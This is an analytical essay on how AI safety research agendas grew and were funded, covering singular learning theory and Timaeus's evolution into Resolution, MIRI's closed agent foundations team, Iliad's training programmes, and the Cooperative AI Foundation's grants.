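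By 2026 PIBBSS was expanding again. The Cape Town fellowship gives it a second cohort in the same year and pays $3,000 a month plus accommodation, while the London fellowship pays $4,000 and helps with housing. PIBBSS and the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, also offer two-year postdoctoral positions on the mathematics of interpretability, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. These positions last long enough to meet Kidd's standard for training connectors. They are also ordinary academic jobs that a mathematician can take without leaving the profession, although the subject is again interpretability.

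## Singular learning theory: from small grants to a $160 million organisation

ARIA and PIBBSS each planned how to recruit researchers before they had any, whereas singular learning theory (SLT) came into AI safety through a few researchers who already wanted to work on it and went looking for money. In 2023 these researchers founded an organisation called Timaeus with $142,000. Less than three years later they helped to set up Resolution, which has a $160 million grant.

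### What makes a model singular

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who proposed using SLT for AI alignment, explained in episode 31 of AXRP (2024) that classical statistics usually assumes that each parameter setting gives a different model. Statisticians call models that meet this assumption regular. Neural networks don't meet it, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's answers.

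A small example is a model that multiplies its input by a × b. The model behaves identically with a = 2, b = 3 and with a = 1, b = 6. If the right answer is to multiply by zero, the correct settings lie on two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross where both are zero. Mathematicians call such a crossing a singularity. Algebraic geometry is the branch of mathematics that studies these shapes, and SLT applies it to learning, according to *singular learning theory*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory.

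The local learning coefficient measures how much a model's parameters can vary around a given setting before its error, or loss, rises. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss stays below 0.0001 only while w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can be between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. For any small limit ε on the loss, the width of the first range is proportional to ε^(1/2) and the second to ε^(1/4). The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the learning coefficients. In a regular model each parameter contributes 1/2, so a model whose coefficient is less than half its number of parameters behaves as if it had fewer parameters.

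Nobody can calculate the coefficient of a large network exactly, so researchers estimate it. A program starts from the trained network and moves the parameters at random, while a pull towards low loss keeps them close to where they started. The average rise in loss, multiplied by the strength of the pull, gives the estimate. The method also gives 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

### Why behaviour might form in stages

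Watanabe's results describe an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting against the data. After n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss there and λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 examples the simple solution scores 1,192 and the complicated one 1,461, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples the scores are 11,115 and 10,576, and it prefers the complicated one. The change comes at about 43,000 examples.

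Murfet and his colleagues hoped to find similar changes in real training, which makes many small adjustments rather than comparing every setting. They called this research developmental interpretability. If a harmful behaviour forms at a recognisable stage, developers might notice it then and change the training data, instead of hoping to catch it when they test the finished model. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, compared AI to early steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters.

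### Workshops, a Discord server and the first donors

Researchers were meeting to discuss the agenda before it had an organisation. About 40 people attended a conference on SLT and alignment in Berkeley in the summer of 2023, and roughly 140 more joined online. In the following months the organisers held a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a week-long conference in Oxford. Between these events, people met in online seminars and on a Discord server. The group also published lectures, a list of open problems and a software package, so newcomers could teach themselves the mathematics and find something to work on.

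Timaeus announced itself in October 2023. Its $142,000 came through Manifund to fund a six-month test of whether developmental interpretability was viable. The main donors included Ryan Kidd, who later gave money to PIBBSS, and Evan Hubinger, who had supervised Hoogland at the MATS fellowship and now advised Timaeus. The donors could decide quickly because some of them already knew the people involved. A group without such contacts would have found it much harder to raise as much.

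| Date | Staff | Funding | Pay and runway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | core team of 4 | $142,000 | could use $500,000 more |
| February 2024 | 6 | still raising money for the year | pay well below the usual rate; runway to October 2024 |
| Mid-2024 | 6.5 full-time posts | $800,000 since October 2023 | runway to January 2025 |
| Early 2025 | 8, soon up to 12 | about $2.5m for 2025 | $70,000–140,000 in a job advert |

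In February 2024 Timaeus said that its staff accepted low pay because they believed in the mission, but that low pay would eventually drive excellent researchers away. By January 2026 it was basing pay on a range of $80,000–160,000.

Raising money remained difficult even after good early results. In its 2024 funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus listed Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as supporters. It asked for another $670,000 and received $80,680, about 12%. More money came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025). If Timaeus counted both grants in full towards its $2.5 million income for 2025, this one funder supplied about 62% of it, well before Resolution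 existed.

Murfet, the agenda's most important recruit, did not come through a programme. By May 2024 he had spent three or four years studying what SLT could reveal about neural networks. He had a tenured post in pure mathematics at the University of Melbourne, so Timaeus could begin with a senior scientist whose job didn't depend on Timaeus's next grant. Five of the 13 outside collaborators Timaeus named at its launch were doctoral students at Melbourne. This was much like Kitcher's remedy, in which a laboratory head moves with a whole group.

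Murfet later gave up tenure to direct research at Timaeus full-time. He was still at the university in mid-2024, when Timaeus had only about six months of runway. Leaving such a secure job shows how strongly he believed in the agenda, but it also made the agenda more vulnerable to a loss of funding.

### Skalse's criticism

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) disputed one of the agenda's main attractions, the idea that SLT explains why neural networks generalise, or do well on examples they haven't seen. Joar Skalse had attended the Berkeley conference, and he later co-wrote the paper that defined guaranteed safe AI.

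A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits and then recognise new ones. Skalse would expect a polynomial with 500,000 parameters, fitted to 50,000 points, to predict new points very badly. SLT seemed to explain the difference: learning favours regions with a low learning coefficient, these regions contain simple functions, and simple functions generalise.

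Skalse mainly objected to the second step. He described a model that uses 15 parameters to fit curves with only five coefficients, and argued that in this model a complicated curve has a lower learning coefficient than a simple one. The model meets the theory's assumptions but would generalise badly, so the theory alone cannot explain why neural networks generalise well.

Murfet was not sure that the learning coefficients in this example were what Skalse said, but he agreed that someone could build a model with the same problem. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all, but that the results were "far from resolving" why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

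They still disagreed about how much progress SLT had made on the second question. The theory links a low coefficient to low error on new data, so Murfet thought it at least reduced the problem to explaining why networks end up with low loss and low coefficients. Skalse accepted that this was a real step, but he thought it more promising to study directly how a network's parameters determine its behaviour, since he believed far more parameter settings give simple functions than complicated ones.

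Patrick Forré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, pointed out that Skalse's example depends on how the parameters produce the curves. SLT takes this into account, contrary to what Skalse had written, because the learning coefficient depends on it. The correction is fair, but it doesn't establish a link between a low coefficient and a simple function, so Skalse's main point stands.

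The exchange also revealed a risk in recruiting for a little-known agenda. Murfet had met people in Berkeley who believed that SLT had solved the second question, and he accepted that introductory posts about the theory had encouraged this belief. One of these posts was *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, whose author replied that almost nobody had heard of SLT when he wrote it, so it made sense to get readers' attention first and add the details later. This approach probably brings in more people, but some of them will have joined because of a claim that the agenda's leader doesn't make.

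The dispute did much less damage to developmental interpretability, because researchers can look for stages in training without first explaining generalisation. Murfet said the theory's value lay in understanding how structure emerges during training, and Skalse also thought it could help with this.

### The results that won support

The first test was to measure the learning coefficient in a realistic network. Within four months of its launch, Timaeus reported accurate estimates for linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Mathematicians can calculate the exact coefficients of these simplified networks, so the researchers could check their estimates.

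They then tracked the coefficient during the training of a small language model with 3 million parameters. Changes in the coefficient revealed stages that were hard to see in the loss alone. According to Timaeus, the stages matched patterns in the text, such as common pairs of words and, later, sequences that repeat something from earlier in the passage. Timaeus had expected sudden transitions, but some changes were gradual, so it began calling them developmental stages. The idea then applied to more networks but was harder to disprove.

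Another experiment is a better test of the theory because it examines the trade-off between accuracy and complexity that the formula predicts. Small networks saw examples of numerical relationships and had to predict the next value. The networks memorised the relationships when the training data contained only a few, and learned a general method when it contained many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorising, which was more accurate on the training data but more complicated. This fits the theory, though the task was designed to be simple.

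By early 2025 Timaeus could apply its methods to models with billions of parameters. It had feared that larger models would need an impractical number of random samples, but a few hundred were often enough. Several of the papers passed peer review, and one was a spotlight at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

These results attracted people who weren't convinced by the whole theory. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI and donated to Timaeus in 2024, commented on its funding request that he did not understand SLT well enough to judge it. He was wary because earlier elegant theories had explained less about neural networks than people hoped. He donated mainly because the team impressed him, and he thought they would notice if they reached a dead end. He also advised Timaeus informally and disclosed that FAR.AI could earn a little from Timaeus's growth. The UK AI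 Security Institute worked with Timaeus on two projects and became one of its funders.

Practical safety benefits came more slowly. In August 2026, Hoogland reported on the four projects proposed in the 2024 funding request. Timaeus had not published the planned method for telling whether a model understands a test or has memorised it, though some of the ideas went into a paper on compressing models. It had not built a detector for hidden behaviours or done the proposed study of attacks that use very long prompts. The fourth project led to two papers, one of them at the 2026 ICML conference. Timaeus had received only an eighth of the money it asked for, so this isn't a damning record. But Resolution's founders, including Murfet and Hoogland, wrote in June 2026 that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers train the most advanced models.

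### Resolution and its grant

In June 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and two colleagues from Timaeus founded a non-profit called Sequent with three people from the AI Security Institute's Alignment Team, which had run the £30 million Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the non-profit. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, because a start-up was already called Sequent. The new name partly refers to SLT. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that to resolve a singularity is to rewrite it in a form that is easier to analyse.

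Resolution aims to give people better reasons to trust an advanced AI before anyone trains it. Its founders don't think any single agenda is likely to achieve this, so they plan to pursue several and use AI to do much of the work. They see SLT as a way to find out when and how training can change a model's behaviour. It cannot determine what the behaviour should be, so they look to scalable oversight for this, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

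The founders also wanted a large organisation for practical reasons. A large organisation can spread the cost of good security, which AI companies may require before giving outsiders access to their best models, and it is easier for donors to fund. The founders planned to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have 40–80 full-time staff within two years.

In July, Resolution announced that Coefficient Giving had given it more than that:

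- The base grant is $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers.
- Another $52 million depends on a combination of successful hiring and how much computing power Resolution needs.

The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The base grant alone is about 43 times what Timaeus had for 2025. Resolution pays well above the norm for charities and universities, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. By August, Resolution had almost 30 staff, had merged with Timaeus, and was already preparing to raise about ten times as much money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

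### Has SLT become independent?

SLT now has far more money behind it but fewer funders. Timaeus had received money from at least six sources by 2026, although one gave much more than the rest. Resolution is starting with only one funder, Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving had dropped Timaeus in 2025, the group might have gone back to four or five people on small grants, and Murfet could perhaps still have returned to a university. An organisation with dozens of well-paid staff and large computing bills would find it much harder to shrink like that.

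Once it has shown results, Resolution intends to find other funders and so depend less on Coefficient Giving. It hopes for donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. But the founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because they "might need to yell" if alignment turns out to be too hard, and donors whose wealth comes from those companies may not want them to. Jack Clark welcomed Resolution's independence for the same reason in *Import AI 461*, although he co-founded Anthropic.

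SLT is also only one of three subjects under learning theory, which is itself one of five broad areas of interest listed by Resolution's founders. Research directors will have considerable freedom to choose their own projects and staff, and four of the seven founders came from Timaeus, so SLT is unlikely to disappear soon. But the $52 million does not depend on any result in SLT. If Resolution found scalable oversight more promising, it could move people there without losing the grant. That might be good for AI safety and for the researchers, who would keep their jobs, but SLT, the agenda that brought them together, would shrink.

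Some people outside Resolution still use these ideas. In his August report, Hoogland mentioned that someone else had independently built the kind of detector Timaeus had planned, using a closely related method. This is stronger evidence of interest than anything Timaeus staff did, because Timaeus had not organised the work. Gleave had also noticed that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, another research organisation, was starting to study how networks develop during training, although such work need not use SLT. Researchers in statistics also study the mathematics, and they do not need AI safety funding to continue.

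The number of people working on SLT for safety elsewhere is much harder to establish. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, the subfield's entry in Arb Research's 2025 Shallow Review, gives an estimate of 10–50 full-time staff but names only Hoogland. Timaeus expected to have up to 12 staff that year, so it may have employed anything from a quarter of the subfield to nearly all of it. At its launch, Timaeus named academic collaborators in Amsterdam, in Madrid and at Brown University. Nobody seems to have published a count of the groups that remain outside Resolution.

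The merger may also make it harder for newcomers to join the field, because Resolution does not plan to hire people who need much mentoring. Timaeus hired research assistants and mentored people through MATS and similar programmes. Hoogland came to SLT with a master's degree in physics and a MATS fellowship, and Resolution might not have hired him at that stage. Universities could train the next group, but Murfet has left the university where much of the early work took place. Resolution could bring in new people by using its budget for outside grants to fund doctoral students or postdoctoral posts in SLT, though the money would still come from Coefficient Giving.

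## Agent foundations: MIRI's programme, its end, and Iliad

Resolution could move its staff from singular learning theory to another agenda without losing its grant. Agent foundations lost its main employer in a similar way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, made the agenda its main work in 2013 and parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, when it still had enough money for about two years. A newer non-profit, Iliad, now brings mathematicians into AI safety in larger numbers, though only some of them will work on agent foundations.

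### Can an agent trust its successor?

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and rational decisions are. One of its problems is how designers can ensure that an AI system that can rewrite its own program keeps certain safety properties in every later version. The system can't predict in detail what a more capable version will do, so it has to trust that version on general grounds, such as knowing its goals. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) calls his work on this problem the Tiling Agents programme. He hopes it will also help settle when people can justifiably trust an AI.

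Suppose the system acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and the new version will follow the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the new version in advance, the system would have to prove that everything provable from those axioms is true. It can't, because by Löb's theorem a consistent set of axioms can prove "if we can prove S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The system could approve a new version with weaker axioms, but then each version could prove less than the one before.

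Another problem is logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has checked them. An agent with no time to calculate the trillionth digit of π should presumably give 7 a one-in-ten chance. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. An agent that tries to predict its own decisions has the same difficulty, since it can't run its whole program in advance.

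### How MIRI built a research group

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky then realised that greater intelligence does not necessarily bring better morals, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, by its chief executive Malo Bourgon, the institute spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking. It began working on agent foundations in 2013.

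MIRI published a research agenda and recruited through workshops for computer scientists, a summer fellows programme and internships. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people retrain for AI safety, which MIRI expected to take three to six months per person.

The group was small. Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than its income. Nate Soares, then its executive director, said he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI spent more than that between 2019 and 2023, at $5.4–7.7 million a year, but by then agent foundations was no longer its main focus.

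### What the reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, examined this research unusually closely. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results, chosen partly to show what its newer staff could do. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and consulted four advisers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

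The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, a scenario that looks much more likely now than it did then.

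A few opinions were more favourable. One reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written the paper on how a proof system can reason about itself. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for. This may well have been true, but if so, an outsider would also find it very hard to discover that the research was going badly.

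Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it. Its reasons for funding MIRI were close to Kitcher's argument for dividing the work. MIRI's approach added variety, ordinary funders were unlikely to support it, and MIRI seemed to bring new people into AI safety without taking them from better places. But Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it, which would have made it harder for others to recruit.

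A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives as the main reason a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, by a single highly regarded machine-learning researcher. No outside reviewer had seen this result in 2016, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it now thought MIRI had a real chance of producing something extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

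It is uncomfortable that so much money depended on whether the funder happened to find one qualified reader who liked the work.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years. Spread evenly, the two grants came to about $2.6 million a year while they overlapped, or between a third and a half of MIRI's spending. MIRI received further major support in 2020 and 2021 and did not need to run a fundraiser in the following years.

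### Why MIRI closed the team

MIRI's leaders moved away from the agenda in stages. From 2017 they put most of their effort into new research directions that needed more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support agent foundations, which was separate from the push, on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

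Then AI advanced faster than some of them had expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put human-level AI nine years away. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make human minds more capable. Meanwhile, politicians and the public were taking warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI decided to campaign for an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI. In the *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) announced a new technical AI governance team, which MIRI hoped to expand from two people to between five and eight by the end of the year.

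The agent foundations researchers left at the end of June. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding. A reader commenting on the newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not support the research the pause was for. Someone from MIRI replied that the leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, although the commenter thought it was good that the work existed.

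Not everyone at MIRI had agreed with the change of strategy. Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research, thought that in the longer run MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning. She suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards.

MIRI ended the programme because it had lost confidence that there was enough time for the approach to work, not because it was short of money. MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, so diversifying its donors would not have protected the team. The researchers had not given up on the approach and planned to continue independently.

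### Where the researchers went

Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he asked readers for support. Discussions about the team's future, and then job and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had not yet secured a grant, so he opened a page on Patreon, where people can pay creators monthly. A commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then available to earn a salary.

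Many of the mathematicians in ARIA's programme had university posts to fall back on. MIRI was outside mainstream academia, so its staff had less protection when it changed direction. MIRI had kept much of its research private for years, in case publishing it helped people build dangerous AI. Demski found that this secrecy slowed the work by cutting it off from feedback, and it left him feeling burned out. It probably also left some staff with less to show a new employer.

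Scott Garrabrant and others on the team became independent researchers. An outsider had drafted an open letter opposing the closure but, after talking to the team, came to prefer a separate institution that could raise money without depending on people who had lost hope in the work. At that point, the team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda.

A few other small groups continued to work on agent foundations. Leake had started Orthogonal, a European non-profit, before MIRI's team broke up. Its main project was QACI, an attempt to formally specify a goal for an AI that would still be safe if the AI became superintelligent. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* lists a $55,000 grant to Orthogonal from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in July 2023, about a thirtieth of what MIRI spent in 2015.

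Vanessa Kosoy, the main researcher on the learning-theoretic agenda, works with CORAL, a small organisation. She recruits partly by mentoring PIBBSS fellows, and for 2026 she asked for applicants who had already proved original theorems. The best might get a paid fellowship at CORAL afterwards, if CORAL had the money.

The closest successor to MIRI's old programme may be the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which received $79,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. It held a seminar for 30 participants near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* describes the main purpose as giving promising newcomers a deep understanding of large parts of the alignment problem. Demski and Kosoy were among the 19 mentors. The organisers thought there were too few good mentors for one-to-one supervision,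 so they built an app in which participants could offer to teach one another. When asked whether they would recommend the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10.

AFFINE plans another seminar in January 2027 and a longer fellowship. Its core team, which includes people from Orthogonal, asked donors to fund two months of minimum-wage pay while they prepared both programmes.

### Iliad's conferences and courses

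Iliad began as a conference in the summer of 2024, weeks after MIRI's team left. It brought together more than 100 people interested in mathematical approaches to alignment. Tickets were free, and participants could propose and lead their own sessions. The 2025 conference in Berkeley was about the same size, and Good Ventures lists a $200,000 grant for it, which Open Philanthropy recommended. The organisers planned for 150 to 200 people at the August 2026 conference, according to *Announcing: ILIADIII*.

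The Iliad organisation dates from May 2025. Later that year it offered a pilot programme with PIBBSS, described in *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*. Researchers in mathematics, physics and related subjects spent six weeks developing a research proposal with a mentor, in London or remotely. Iliad then replaced the pilot with a taught course, the Intensive, and a mentored research programme, the Fellowship.

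| Programme | Start | Length | Support for each participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residency with PIBBSS | after November 2025 deadline | 6 weeks | $6,000–15,000, depending on seniority |
| Intensives, London | April and June 2026 | about 4 weeks | travel and housing |
| Intensive, Berkeley | August 2026 | 3 weeks | $5,000 for travel and housing |
| Intensives, London and Berkeley | September, October and November 2026 | 4 weeks | $5,000 for travel and housing |
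| Summer Fellowship, London | June 2026 | 3 months | mentoring |
| Autumn Fellowship, London | September 2026 | 3 months | $6,000 a month for travel and housing |
| Three extra Fellowships, London or the San Francisco area | October, November and December 2026 | 11 or 14 weeks | fully funded |

The first three Intensives had about 16, 15 and 37 participants. Applications per cohort rose tenfold between April and September, and Iliad (2026) hopes to run two cohorts every month in 2027 if it has the applicants and the money. By August it had 15 to 20 full-time staff. If all 37 people in the August cohort received the full allowance, the allowances alone cost $185,000, almost as much as the grant for the 2025 conference.

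Iliad added the extra Fellowships in summer 2026 because "timelines are short", according to its announcement. A single form covers all three and takes about ten minutes. The cohorts overlap, so four groups of fellows will need mentors at the same time in early December. Iliad is also using fellows to help teach the Intensives. Its director of education calls Iliad "a chaotic place" and says staff wrote almost all of the first course no more than two days before teaching it. A course can improve quickly, but it is much harder to produce mentors at short notice.

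Iliad selects people for its autumn programmes by "estimated mathematical strength", according to *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*. It doesn't require a doctorate, even for the Fellowship. An applicant who asked whether a physics degree and some courses with proofs would be enough was told that they would, and that Anthropic's model Claude could "fill in the rest". Selecting on mathematics lets Iliad recruit people who have never heard of alignment, much as ARIA did with its category theorists. It may work less well for finding people for agent foundations, where deciding what to define is often harder than proving something about it.

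Iliad is also trying to supply some of what the subject lacked under MIRI. It has published its course materials, including exercises with solutions, according to Udell. It is helping to start an academic journal and new research organisations. A journal could give mathematicians a publication that a university might recognise, though a new one will take years to earn a reputation.

### How much of Iliad is agent foundations?

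Agency is one of five groups of topics in the first Intensive, alongside alignment, learning, interpretability and safety guarantees. The conferences had a similar mixture. Of the 11 speakers ILIAD had confirmed for 2024, Garrabrant, Kosoy and John Wentworth most clearly represent agent foundations. Most of the others work on singular learning theory, computational mechanics or related subjects. Of the six people ILIAD named for 2025, only Garrabrant had been on MIRI's team.

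A fifth to a quarter is therefore a reasonable guess at the agenda's share, though lists of topics and speakers are a crude measure. If a fifth of the 68 people in the first three Intensives went on to agent foundations, the agenda would gain about 14 recruits, more than the nine core researchers Soares wanted in 2016. But the course lasts only three or four weeks, and the first cohort finished only in spring 2026, so nobody can yet say how many will find paid work on the agenda.

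MIRI's old community probably made Iliad easier to start, but it was not the only thing that made Iliad possible. Garrabrant and Kosoy gave the first conference some continuity with the earlier research, and MIRI had left problems and results that others could teach. Iliad's executive director, Gietelink Oldenziel, has posted about the future of agent foundations and a 2025 meeting on it at Carnegie Mellon University, and has also posted announcements for Timaeus. Many of the roughly 15 people who wrote the Intensive came through his contacts. Without MIRI's former staff, Iliad could still have recruited from singular learning theory and PIBBSS, but it would have had much less to teach about agents.

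### Did the research achieve anything?

The critics can quote MIRI's own leaders, who concluded that alignment research, including MIRI's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Open Philanthropy's reviewers had reached a similar view of agent foundations eight years earlier. Since then, companies have built their most capable systems by training neural networks, and the agenda has had no obvious effect on how they do it. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one reader asked for a list of its outputs and what each had cost. After MIRI's first reply, commenters discussed which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell.

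Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the agent foundations team looked to him like "a slam dunk at the time". He said it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He was speaking for himself and gave no examples. He also said that a larger research push around 2020 had produced essentially nothing. Logical induction is probably the best example for his case, because it persuaded a respected outsider who had no need to flatter MIRI.

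Other defenders think people are judging the work too soon. AFFINE argues that researchers still lack the concepts to state the alignment problem properly, and that programmes demanding results within months push newcomers towards easier questions. Its organisers also expect AI to become very good at clearly stated problems with checkable answers, which would leave people who can find the right question in short supply.

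This is a fair reason for patience, but it gives a funder little evidence to judge by. AFFINE's organisers mainly wanted participants to think freely, without worrying about output, and they admit that they can't measure this. They can point to the number of whiteboards people filled, but published definitions and theorems would be better evidence, especially if researchers outside the group started to use them.

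## Cooperative AI: a foundation started with $15 million from one donor

Timaeus and PIBBSS began on small, short-term grants, but the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems cooperate, had a $15 million commitment from a Swiss non-profit before it legally existed. In 2024 almost all of the foundation's income still came from that donor, though by 2026 other funders were offering money for similar research.

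### Two agents that fail to agree

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a factory would pay up to £3,000 for a delivery, and a haulier would make it for anything above £2,000. Any price in between benefits both, and together they gain £1,000. Each leaves the negotiation to an AI agent. A mild agent proposes an even split but will settle for £200 of the gain, while a tough agent refuses to take less than £800.

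| | Haulier's agent is mild | Haulier's agent is tough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory's agent is mild | £500 each | factory £200, haulier £800 |
| Factory's agent is tough | factory £800, haulier £200 | no deal, so neither gains |

A tough agent does better against a mild one, so each owner is tempted to use a tough agent. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, each agent is tough 60% of the time. Both are therefore tough in 36% of negotiations, and those deals fall through. Each side gains £320 on average, compared with £500 if both agents were always mild.

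Each agent does what its owner wants, so testing one agent alone might reveal nothing wrong. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), most safety evaluations still test models in isolation.

An obvious remedy, having a broker guarantee each side £100 if the agents reach deadlock, can leave both sides worse off because being tough becomes less risky. In the new equilibrium the agents are tough 75% of the time, and each side's average gain falls to £275. There are also two equilibria in which one agent is always tough and the other always gives way, and the owners disagree about which is better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes a talk on this problem by Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research. He suggested looking for changes that improve the result without having to predict which equilibrium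 the agents will reach.

Research on cooperation can also backfire. An agent that can bind itself to a promise is easier to make agreements with, but it can also use that ability to make threats believable. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore wants to favour abilities that make people better off in many settings over those that are equally useful for deception or coercion, but it is often hard to tell in advance which kind a project will produce.

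### How the field got its name and its money

Computer scientists had studied systems of many agents long before anyone called the subject cooperative AI. The name became established in 2020 with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, and a first workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In May 2021 Dafoe and others used a commentary in Nature to make the case for the agenda to a wider scientific audience and to announce the foundation that would fund it.

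The donor was the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which was founded in 2019, later renamed Polaris Ventures, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The *Polaris Ventures* entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site, puts its assets at about $200 million in July 2022. In September 2021 the center committed another $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by Vincent Conitzer. The two commitments total $18 million, over 120 times what Timaeus had when it started.

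### What the foundation buys

The foundation spent very little at first. The income and spending figures below come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, and the reserves and staff numbers from OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | £2.42m | £1.97m | £2.37m |
| Spending | £0.09m | £2.35m | £1.73m |
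| Reserves at the end of the year | £2.46m | £2.08m | £2.72m |
| Staff | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Grants made up £1.81 million of the spending in 2023 and £1.03 million in 2024. The foundation counts a grant when it makes the offer, so some of this money pays for work in later years.

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists 12 research grants from 2021 to 2024, worth about $3.1 million in total. They range from £10,000 to $500,000, and all went to universities. One helped Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford hire its first postdoctoral researcher. Conitzer's laboratory received $500,000 on top of the donor's $3 million. Other grants paid for research on how to define an agent's intentions and whether selfish agents develop norms for sharing a limited resource. In July 2025 the foundation listed five more grants, none larger than $214,000, and said it had made another four that year.

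The foundation also pays for contests, which are a cheap way to get many people to try the subject. A $134,175 grant supported one in 2023 that attracted 117 teams, at about $1,150 per team. The next year's contest, for agents built on language models, had 197 participants, who made 878 submissions. Fifteen of these beat the best agent the organisers used for comparison. Such contests probably recruit few people by themselves, but they leave behind a shared set of tests.

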